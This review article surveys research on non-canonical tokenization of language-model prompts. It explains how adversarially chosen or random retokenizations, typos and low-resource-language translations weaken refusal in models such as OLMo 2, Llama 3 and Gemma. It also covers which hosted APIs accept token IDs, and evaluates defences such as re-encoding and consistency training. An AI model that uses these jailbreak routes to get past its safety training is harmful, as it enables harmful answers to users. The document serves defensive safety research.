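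The three models rank in the same order by tolerance of non-canonical tokenization as by accuracy on canonical text, which suggests that stronger models cope better. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that two newer models also did fairly well. Random tokenization lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9%, compared with 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are averages over 27 languages, and results varied considerably between languages.

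Understanding declines gradually as the tokens get smaller. Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions with four options each and sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance for all three models they tested. A single split usually matters little. Wolf and colleagues tried every possible single split in 20 sentences, and only a few changed the model's predictions much.

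Non-canonical tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it turns 8492079913 into 849·207·991·3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as 8·492·079·913, so that each break falls at a power of a thousand. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no further training. Character-level tokens raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

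### When the tolerance develops

However, when Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which had only been through pretraining, both produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Models from the same families answered far more fluently after post-training, and much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning.

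Yet the base model understands the words. Zheng and colleagues asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a retokenized word and correct any typos, and they succeeded 90.8% and 92.0% of the time, respectively. In a second test, the researchers paired a misspelled word in canonical tokens with a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens and asked the models which was misspelled. The models scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

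Zheng and colleagues conclude that both the base model and the instruction-tuned model treat retokenized text as if it were full of spelling mistakes. The base model continues the text with similar mistakes, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose however badly the user writes.

Their training experiments support this explanation. They fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses, and scored its spelling by the share of common words. The score was 0.786 with a chat template and 0.07 when they joined instruction and response without any template. A plain template with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked as well, so the exact markers don't matter. But a template around two halves of an ordinary text gave only 0.181. The model apparently has to learn from real exchanges that a reply need not imitate the message before it.

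Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems in canonical and retokenized form at successive points in its training. They compared the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. During pretraining, the activations for the two forms moved closer together in all the layers they report except the final one, where the average difference grew. The model therefore learns to process different tokenizations of a text similarly, though never identically, well before anyone trains it as an assistant.

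The model's ability to solve the problems from retokenized prompts grew slowly during pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. The same happened with canonical prompts, so part of the jump came from the model getting better at answering in general. That general improvement doesn't undermine the result from Zheng and colleagues, because one of their measures compares each model's answers to retokenized prompts with its answers to canonical ones. Together the two studies suggest that models learn to understand retokenized prompts mostly during pretraining and to give usable answers mostly during fine-tuning.

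Some differences in behaviour remain after this training. OLMo-2-7B solved a few problems only when Jain and colleagues retokenized the prompt, even though they also repeatedly sampled answers using the canonical tokenization.

### How models recover words from letters

A model could understand character-level input by reasoning about the letters directly or by first reassembling them into words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents strong evidence that models reassemble the words.

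They took the model's activation at each letter and looked up the five vocabulary entries whose input embeddings matched it best. A canonical token counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in these lists. For a prompt with the set of canonical tokens T and a layer whose lists together contain the set P, the recovery score is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

In the best layer, R ranged from 51.1% to 96.8% across three models and four benchmarks. The models received only letters, but their activations contained many of the tokens they would normally have received.

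To test whether the model uses these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At the letters of each word, they subtracted the component of the activation along that word's output embedding. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started late, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. They also blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, among letters of the same canonical token. Blocking it in the early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy.

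The recovery score does not explain why some models handle character-level input better than others. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56–71% of the tokens, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, which recovered 51–55%. But character-level input reduced Llama's accuracy by 31–36 points and Qwen's by only 2–9. Timing may be part of the reason, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery correlated with tolerance within a model family, but they could not attribute the differences between families to any single design feature.

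### What happens to refusal

Geh and colleagues found that models often fail to refuse a harmful request even when they can reassemble it from noncanonical tokens. They searched for tokenizations that would weaken refusal in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, without changing the text of the requests. They then generated 32 responses per request. The table gives the average score for canonical tokens, then for the tokenizations they found.

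| Requests | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | .023 → .275 | .020 → .150 | .015 → .214 |
| Malicious | .176 → .517 | .042 → .104 | .036 → .238 |
| Masterkey | .272 → .451 | .219 → .290 | .231 → .370 |

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, explain how StrongREJECT produces these scores. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It also rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5. In the form given by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the score is

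score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625.

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. One method searches for refusal phrases and counts confused replies as successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overestimated harm by an average of 0.484, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.012. The higher scores in the table are therefore unlikely to come only from confused replies that contain no refusal phrase. Since no response can score above 1, Llama 3's average of 0.275 also means that at least 27.5% of its responses were not refusals and contained something useful.

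AdvBench gives the clearest comparison because the models almost never answered its requests in canonical form. The other two sets start from higher scores, at least for some models, possibly in part because they contain requests that models have little reason to refuse. For example, Souly and colleagues found that GPT-4 readily answered a question in the Malicious set about something that is legal in many places.

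AdvBench is less varied than its size suggests, since 24 of its 520 requests are for the same kind of instructions. Geh and colleagues report a standard error of .0024 for Llama 3's score of .275, apparently calculated as if the 32 responses to each request were independent. If the responses to each request were identical, the error would be √32 times as large, about .014, which is still far smaller than the rise of .252.

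The number of attempts can also distort such results. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack, and a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Geh and colleagues average over all 32 responses instead of taking the worst one, so repetition alone does not raise their scores. But because of the search, their scores measure vulnerable cases, and a random tokenization would probably have a smaller effect.

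Wolf and colleagues later repeated the test on OLMo-2-7B with a different judge. The model gave no unsafe answers to 200 AdvBench requests in canonical form, but the attack succeeded on 40% of them with tokenizations found by search. Geh and colleagues also found that the separate safety classifiers that screen a chat model's requests missed harmful requests more often when they were in non-canonical form.

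All of these models are small. Geh and colleagues describe theirs as having 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Wolf and colleagues tested none larger than 7 billion. Larger models would probably understand retokenized requests better, which could help them recognize the harm or help them give a useful answer. These results do not show which effect is stronger.

### Why more distance does not always mean more harm

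Before they searched for tokenizations, Geh and colleagues sampled them at random for a single harmful request. They drew 16 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical sequence and generated 32 responses to each. Llama 3's score rose with distance at first and then fell, while OLMo 2's tended to keep rising.

A simple model explains the first pattern. The average score is the probability that the model does not refuse, multiplied by the average quality of its answers. Splitting the text more finely makes the model refuse less often but also makes its answers worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 10% of the time near the canonical tokenization, with an average quality of 0.9, for a score of 0.09. Further away, it might answer 50% of the time with quality 0.7, for a score of 0.35. At the greatest distance, it might answer 90% of the time with quality 0.2, and the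 score would fall to 0.18 because the answers are worse, not because the model refuses more often.

Souly and colleagues found the same trade-off in other methods of getting around refusal. They tested 37 methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so its scores could vary only with the quality of its answers. The methods that got the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. Researchers who see a low score therefore need to check whether the model refused or failed to understand.

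Geh and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2's score kept rising because it retains the meaning of retokenized text better than the much smaller models they compared it with. Zheng and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B understood such text worst, but they compared it with models of similar size, so both findings can be correct. However, the evidence for the rise in OLMo 2's score comes from one request.

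### Who is exposed

Using a non-canonical tokenization requires control over the token IDs that reach the model, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer has. The added risk is limited because people with access to the weights can also remove refusals by further training, as Dolphin's developers did. Retokenization needs no training, but it tends to make the answers worse.

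Hosted models may be exposed if their interface accepts token IDs, although a service could check or convert the IDs before passing them to the model. OpenAI lists arrays of tokens as a valid prompt for its completions endpoint, which offers three old models and which OpenAI says received its final update in July 2023. *POST /completions*, documentation from the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, also describes prompts that the user has already tokenized. vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run models, has an interface that takes and returns token IDs.

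Most people use a service that accepts only text, so they cannot choose the tokens. Geh and colleagues state that such services prevent the attack. Their search also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

Text-only services still have a related weakness, because changing the spelling changes the tokens. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, random typing errors raised the share of unsafe answers from OLMo-2-7B from 0% to 19.5%. This fits the finding that models treat retokenized text as misspelled text. But spelling errors change the text as well as the tokens, so the result does not show how much of the effect comes from tokenization.

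### Can a provider simply re-encode the input?

A provider that accepts token IDs could convert them to text and tokenize that text again before passing it to the model. Geh and colleagues object that this defence completely solves the problem only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that each text corresponds to exactly one token sequence and vice versa. Real tokenizers are not bijective; in Gemma 2, for example, two different IDs stand for the letter "q". They count 8,381 pairs of IDs that share a string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

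The objection asks for more than the defence needs. Write enc for turning text into tokens and dec for turning tokens into text. Vieira and colleagues define canonicalization as

φ(t) = enc(dec(t))

The only requirement for φ to work properly is that encoding any text x and then decoding it returns x, so dec(enc(x)) = x. If a user submits any token sequence t that spells x, then φ(t) = enc(x), which is the canonical sequence by definition. Applying φ again changes nothing, because enc(dec(enc(x))) = enc(x).

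A bijection would also require enc(dec(t)) = t for every token sequence t. There would then be no non-canonical sequences to defend against. The defence works because it maps many sequences to one, so all three tokenizations of "hugs" in the toy vocabulary from the first section become hug·s.

The same applies to duplicate IDs. If a user submits the unusual ID for "q", decoding gives "q" and encoding gives the ID that the tokenizer normally uses, so the model never receives the unusual one.

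Counting pairs also inflates the number of duplicates. If n IDs share a string, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 788 IDs sharing one string would be enough to produce Llama 3's total. Many of these IDs may be tokens that contain only part of a character. Software that decodes them one at a time usually shows the same replacement symbol for all of them, even though their bytes differ. A provider avoids this confusion by decoding the whole sequence at once, which rejoins the parts into characters.

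### What re-encoding loses

Re-encoding discards information about which of the possible token sequences the user sent. This does not matter to someone who only wants an answer to ordinary text. However, a user who groups digits from the right to improve arithmetic would lose that benefit, and researchers could no longer study non-canonical input through the service.

Some tokenizers also change the text itself. In a test of 5,000 lines of Turkish text, *Morpheus* (2026) found that byte-level BPE decoded every line back exactly, while a BPE tokenizer that first normalizes the text did so for 98.7% of lines. The failures included a superscript 2 that became an ordinary 2 and runs of spaces that became a single space. Such a tokenizer already makes these changes to prompts sent as text, so re-encoding prompts sent as token IDs only subjects them to the same changes.

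The larger practical problem arises when software retokenizes the model's own output. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on responses it has generated. If the software stores a response as text and tokenizes it again for training, the new tokens can differ from the ones the model produced. Training then adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. LMSYS (2026), whose members develop software for running models, reports a similar problem in conversations with several turns. Rebuilding the prompt from stored messages can change spaces and other details, so the beginning no longer matches the previous turn's tokens exactly, as it must for software to reuse earlier computation.

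A provider can avoid most of this by re-encoding only what the user supplies and keeping its own record of the tokens the model generated. The tokenizer must also encode user text as ordinary text even when it matches a special token, such as a chat template marker. Otherwise, the message could change the structure of the conversation.

With these precautions, re-encoding blocks this attack on hosted models with little overhead. It cannot protect open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can skip the step. Those models must be trained to refuse harmful requests however the text is tokenized. Wolf and colleagues largely achieved this in small models by training them on retokenized prompts.

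## Why refusal fails while meaning survives, and training that restores it

Before training OLMo-2-7B to refuse retokenized requests, Wolf and colleagues investigated why it answers them. They looked in the model's activations for the topic of a request and the signal that leads to a refusal, and found that an adversarial tokenization damages the refusal signal much more than the topic information.

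### How often refusal fails

The main tests use 200 AdvBench requests held out of training, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the answers safe or unsafe. Searching for harmful tokenizations raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 40.0%. Random tokenizations that added 21 to 40 tokens produced an unsafe answer in 22.8% of attempts, so much of the effect needs no search. Random retokenization requires only an interface that accepts token IDs, not access to the model's probabilities.

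The true rates are probably lower than Llama-Guard's. One annotator read 56 responses that Llama-Guard had judged unsafe and found that 39 complied with the harmful request. Nine were about something else, seven were refusals and one was garbled. If the same share applied to the 40.0%, the true rate would be about 28%. This correction is rough because the 56 responses come from an earlier version of the experiment. A second classifier, from HarmBench, also gave lower rates throughout, but every trained model was safer than the untrained one under both classifiers.

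That earlier version reported 56.5% instead of 40.0%. The test software had generated answers without opening a turn for the assistant, and the search had left a newline out of the chat template. Wolf and colleagues corrected both errors and repeated all the attacks, but not all the activation analyses described below.

Most single splits had little effect on the base model, and 39.2% made a given continuation of the sentence more probable. The most damaging split, which cut "river" into riv·er, made the continuation about 56 times less probable. A search can use these differences to find damaging combinations that a random draw would find only by luck.

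### Finding topic and refusal in the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. If h is the activation at one token in one layer, a probe with two classes computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for one class, such as harmful requests, and close to 0 for the other. The probe can only separate the classes with a flat boundary, so high accuracy means the activations contain the information in a simple form. Low accuracy means they no longer contain it in that form, though they may still contain it in another.

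Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the model's activations at the last token before the answer, in the last of its 32 layers. The refusal probe separates harmful from harmless requests, and the topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, such as fraud or misinformation. They trained both on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful prompts.

| Tokenization | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
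|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

All 63 prompts are harmful, so the refusal probe's accuracy is the share it classified as harmful. For the topic probe, always choosing the largest group would give 35% accuracy.

Random retokenization lowers the accuracy of both probes. The search lowers the refusal probe's accuracy by another 18 prompts but barely changes the topic probe's, which improves by one prompt. This makes sense because the search looks for tokenizations that make a compliant answer likely, and a model cannot give one if it no longer represents the topic of the request.

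Topic information can also fail while refusal information survives. When Wolf and colleagues aimed a search at the topic probe, it failed on 36 of the 49 prompts it had classified correctly in canonical form, while the refusal probe still classified 90.5% of the 63 prompts as harmful. However, this is one of the experiments they did not repeat after correcting the attack.

The name "refusal probe" can mislead, because Wolf and colleagues trained it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not refusals from answers. *Minionese* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues that found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the instruction and the second at the template tokens after it. A model can still register a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed the refusal. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the two signals point in almost unrelated directions, with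 a cosine of 0.16 according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Wolf and colleagues placed their probe where refusal is supposed to appear, so their result does not show whether OLMo still registers the harm a few tokens earlier. A probe at the end of the instruction could test this.

Canonical tests reveal little about which requests are vulnerable. The strength of the model's tendency to refuse a canonical prompt and the refusal probe's confidence on that prompt each predicted the attack's success about as well as guessing, although these figures also come from the uncorrected attack.

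### Turning refusal back on

The low probe accuracy leaves two explanations for the unsafe answers. Retokenization might break the part of the model that produces refusals, or leave it intact but fail to trigger it. Wolf and colleagues tested which was right by adding the missing signal to the activations.

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They calculated a refusal direction from the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

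r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding r made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. Removing the component along r from the activations made them stop refusing most harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between proper and excessive refusals. The test by Wolf and colleagues needs only one direction that reliably causes refusal.

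They calculated such a direction at layer 16 from canonical prompts. They then reran the 80 retokenized requests that OLMo had answered unsafely, adding the direction to its activations as it generated each answer. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests, and only 5.0% of the answers were unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same length caused no refusals and left 92.5% of the answers unsafe, so merely disturbing the activations does not explain the change.

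This is good evidence that the later steps of refusal still work and that the retokenized prompt does not trigger them. It does not show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at that point. In an earlier run, the same kind of intervention made OLMo refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts, so it would also be a poor defence. The team ran the probes and the steering test only on OLMo-2-7B, and other models may fail differently.

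### Earlier training with random tokenizations

If a model fails because it has seen only canonical tokens, one remedy is to train it on other ways of splitting the text as well. Researchers had done this for years to improve translation. *Subword Regularization* (2018) randomly samples different splits of a translation system's training text, which made translations more accurate, especially when training data were scarce. BPE-dropout (2020) has the same aim and varies the splits by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges.

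*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the canonical sequence instead. It repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same string. This works with any tokenizer and keeps the vocabulary unchanged, so developers can also apply it to an already pretrained model. It was designed to teach models what is inside a token. Small models pretrained this way quickly learned to say which of four words has the most n's, while models pretrained on canonical tokens did not reach high accuracy.

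In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training also protects a model against hostile tokenizations. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same word puzzles. After fine-tuning on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly when they were tokenized canonically, but only 6.1% when a search chose the tokenization. The second score is far below the 25% expected from guessing because the search selects tokenizations that lead to wrong answers. After fine-tuning on tokenizations sampled uniformly from all those at a given distance from the canonical one, the model answered 69.6% correctly when the search chose the tokenization.

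StochasTok gave less protection than this even sampling, probably in part because it cannot produce every tokenization that an attacker's search can find. Steger and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary in which re·vol·ution is a valid tokenization of "revolution". StochasTok splits one token into two at a time, so it could only reach this tokenization through "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary.

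These experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not refusal. When Wolf and colleagues applied StochasTok to OLMo's requests and answers, the retokenization attack's success rate fell to 20.5% at a mild setting and 4.5% at the strongest one. But the model also learned to write in non-canonical tokens, which made up 42% to 92% of its output tokens at the three strongest settings.

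### Why only the prompt should change

Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions that explain this side effect and how to avoid it. The first concerns text that the model must predict. Let q(t | x) be the probability that the training software splits a text x into the token sequence t. The average loss then has a lower limit:

E[−log P(t)] ≥ E[−log P(x)] + E[H(q(· | x))]

E stands for the average over the training data. The first term on the right is the model's loss on the text itself, however it is split. The second is the entropy of the tokenizer,

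H(q(· | x)) = −Σ q(t | x) log q(t | x), over all t in T(x)

which measures how unpredictable the split is. The toy vocabulary from the first section allows three tokenizations of "hugs". If the software picks each with probability 1/3, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Even a model that knows for certain that the next word is "hugs" cannot know which split comes next. The best it can do is give each one a probability of 1/3, and it still loses 1.58 bits on average. With canonical tokenization there is only one possible split, so the entropy is zero.

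The model reaches the lower limit only if it gives the three splits the same probabilities as the software does. Training on retokenized answers therefore rewards the model for producing non-canonical tokens, and OLMo did produce them.

The second proposition covers the case where the software retokenizes the prompt z, keeps the answer x canonical and applies the loss to the answer only. The lowest possible loss is then

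min E[−log P(t_c(x) | t_z)] = H(X | Z)

Here t_z is any tokenization of the prompt, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt's text is known. There is no tokenizer entropy term because the software chooses t_z from the prompt alone, so the choice carries no information about the answer beyond what the text gives and adds nothing to predict. The minimum is the same as with canonical prompts, and a model that reaches it gives the same answer probabilities for every tokenization of a prompt.

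So a model can, in principle, handle all tokenizations and still predict answers as well as possible. But the proposition describes an ideal model with unlimited data, and fine-tuning a real model for a few hundred steps can damage its other abilities.

### Consistency training step by step

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to prompts with misleading additions, such as a role-play frame around a harmful request. On one test set, the training reduced the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also declined more harmless requests. Someone has to decide that a role-play frame should not affect the answer, whereas retokenization leaves the text identical, so no such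 decision is needed.

Wolf and colleagues apply the method as follows:

1. They make two copies of the model. The reference stays frozen, and the student is the copy they train.
2. The reference receives a prompt in canonical tokens and writes an answer of up to 128 tokens. For a harmful request, this is normally a refusal.
3. The software draws eight random tokenizations of the prompt, with 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one on average. The chat template and the answer stay canonical.
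4. The student receives each version of the prompt, followed by the reference's answer. At every token of that answer, the software compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token.
5. The software adjusts the student to reduce the differences for the canonical prompt and for the two tokenizations where they are largest.

For tokenization tᵢ and the reference's answer y, the difference is

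dᵢ = Σⱼ Σᵥ p_ref(v | t_c, y₍<ⱼ₎) · log [ p_ref(v | t_c, y₍<ⱼ₎) / p_student(v | tᵢ, y₍<ⱼ₎) ]

The sums cover each position j in the answer and each vocabulary entry v, and y₍<ⱼ₎ is the part of the answer before position j. If both copies give the same probabilities everywhere, dᵢ is zero. The loss for one prompt is

L = (d₀ + d₍₁₎ + d₍₂₎) / 3

where d₀ belongs to the canonical prompt and the other two are the largest of the eight. Including d₀ keeps the student's normal behaviour from drifting. Using two tokenizations instead of eight saves computation and had no detectable effect on robustness.

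This version matches the outputs of the two copies. Another matches their activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, and doesn't require an answer. Neither version requires labelling requests as harmful or writing refusals. But they can only spread behaviour the model already has, and Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can also make a model consistently unsafe. OLMo was a suitable candidate because it gave no unsafe answers to the canonical test requests.

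### Results on OLMo

Training took 700 steps and used 5,600 prompts. About 28% of them were harmful, drawn repeatedly from 320 AdvBench requests, and the rest came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team then ran a new search against each trained model, so the attack could adapt to it. The last column shows how often the models refused 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark that resemble dangerous ones.

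| Training | Attack success | Refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Output matching on canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, mild setting | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, matching outputs | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, matching activations | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on ready-made answers to the Alpaca prompts stops the attack as well as consistency training does. It may cause somewhat more unnecessary refusals, but the gap in the last column exaggerates the difference. The 23.5% comes from a single training run, and two more runs with different random seeds gave 9.2% and 11.0%. The consistency figures are averages over three runs, in which the rate also varied by a factor of two to three. The loss of accuracy is a clearer disadvantage. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered OLMo's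 score by 12.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 18.5 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 3.3 and 4.6 points for output matching.

The depth of the retokenization matters. The attack succeeded on 16.5% of requests when the sampled tokenizations were only 1.28 times as long as the canonical ones, but on 2.0% when they were 3.62 times as long. Steger and colleagues likewise found that more splits in training gave more protection.

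The training data must also contain harmful requests. After output matching on harmless prompts alone, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time. This training removed about three quarters of the difference between the last-layer activations for retokenized and canonical harmful requests, but the refusal probe classified only 33.3% of attacked prompts as harmful, compared with 31.7% before training. When the training data included harmful requests, the probe classified 92.1% of attacked prompts as harmful after output matching and 98.4% after activation matching. This was the same probe used before training, so the refusal signal had returned in its old form.

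A model can thus process two tokenizations very similarly overall and still lose the small part of the signal that refusal depends on. Training on harmful requests alone, however, produced a model that refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions. The exact share of harmful prompts in the mixture seems to matter less, since activation matching worked about equally well against this attack at 10%, 29% and 50%.

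More tokenizations cannot replace more prompts, at least for output matching. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, using an eighth of the prompts with eight times as many tokenizations of each raised the attack's success rate from 2.2% to 20.6% of sampled answers and increased the drop in GSM8K score from 7.5 to 25.9 points. A version that also matches activations along the answer was much less sensitive to the number of prompts. Each result comes from one training run.

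### Other models and other attacks

Consistency training also worked against retokenization on the two smaller models. Matching outputs reduced the attack's success rate from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the training's effect on an attack that appends a string of unusual text to the request, and on the MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and IFEval benchmarks. Rows for trained models give the change in benchmark points.

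| Model | Training | Suffix attack success | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 65.5% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| | Outputs | 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| | Activations | 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.0% | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| | Outputs | 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| | Activations | 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 46.5% | 53.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
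| | Outputs | 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| | Activations | 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

Matching outputs made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to the suffix attack. Matching activations helped on all three models, but the result for Gemma is misleading because some of its apparent safety came from damage to the model. In that test, 41% of the trained model's responses were degenerate, for example one token repeated many times, and the team does not count such responses as successful attacks. Gemma also lost most of its ability to solve the mathematics problems. The improvement on OLMo is more convincing because few of its responses were degenerate.

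The version that also matches activations along the answer did the least damage to Llama's and Gemma's scores on these benchmarks, but it made the suffix attack succeed more often against OLMo and Gemma. No version was best on every measure. Results were also mixed for a third attack, which changes characters in the request.

Retokenization can also strengthen other attacks, and the training helped more reliably against these combinations. Before the training, prompts that disguise a harmful request succeeded against OLMo 12.0% of the time, or 68.0% when combined with a search for tokenizations. After training, the combined attack succeeded 23.7% of the time with output matching and 12.0% with activation matching.

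### Spelling mistakes have a similar effect

Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful test requests, which raised the untrained OLMo's unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. These typing errors require no access to token IDs and no search, so anyone who can type into a chat window could make them, even by accident.

The trained models are better evidence that tokenization plays a part. Output matching brought the rate on misspelled prompts back to 0% and activation matching brought it to 1.0%, although neither training run included any misspelled prompts. If the failures on retokenized and misspelled prompts were unrelated, training on unusual tokenizations of correctly spelled text should not have fixed the failures on misspelled prompts. This supports Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat retokenized text as misspelled text.

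The trained models did not achieve this by refusing everything with a typo. They refused misspelled everyday instructions no more often than before, but output matching raised refusals of misspelled XSTest prompts by 6.4 points. These figures are less certain than the others because the team detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, a method that missed 7% to 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model. Training again had to include harmful requests. After output matching on harmless prompts alone, the rate of unsafe answers to misspelled requests was 26.5%, higher than without any training.

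### Does safety have to start in pretraining?

Geh and colleagues argue that pretraining is large enough to spread the meaning of a text across many tokenizations, while safety training is too small to do the same for refusal. They conclude that a full solution might require making safety part of pretraining.

The results from Wolf and colleagues fit the diagnosis but weaken the conclusion. Meaning did carry over better than refusal, but 700 steps of fine-tuning with 320 harmful requests removed most of the problem. Steger and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. Pretraining a very small model with StochasTok protected it only mildly, and using StochasTok in fine-tuning as well helped much more. Their larger Llama model became robust even though it was pretrained with canonical tokenization. The experiment with harmless prompts also suggests that random tokenization in pretraining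 would not be enough by itself, because a general tolerance of unusual tokens did not lead to refusal.

A stronger argument for building safety into pretraining is that later fine-tuning can easily undo safety training. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the original OLMo further on ordinary Alpaca instructions, the retokenization attack's success rate rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. They did not test whether the gains from consistency training survive such fine-tuning. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), models with safety built into pretraining retain it substantially better after later fine-tuning, but the approach is expensive.

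In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety material, including rewritten harmful passages and examples of refusals, first appeared. The earlier it appeared, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text in the finished model. Adversarial tokenization weakens this kind of signal, so a clearer separation might help. But the team tested the models with ordinary harmful requests and adversarial suffixes, not with retokenized prompts.

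The two approaches can be combined, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that its pretraining method complements post-training. Researchers could compare them by running the retokenization attack on a safety-pretrained model and a consistency-trained one, before and after fine-tuning both on harmless data.

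## Harmful requests in low-resource languages: how much tokenization explains

Tokenizers usually split low-resource languages into small pieces, and models refuse fewer harmful requests in these languages. The small pieces may be part of the cause, since retokenizing an English request can weaken refusal. But the model has also seen less text in these languages, its safety training may have included none, and the request may be poorly translated. Any of these could also explain the lower refusal rate.

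### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages. They sent the translated requests to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. When the requests were in English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of them.

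The study's best-known result is a 79% success rate in low-resource languages. That figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of four languages, and the rates for single languages are lower. The last column of the table shows what each rate would be if every reply other than a refusal counted as a success.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | All non-refusals |
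|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 82.9% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 81.7% |

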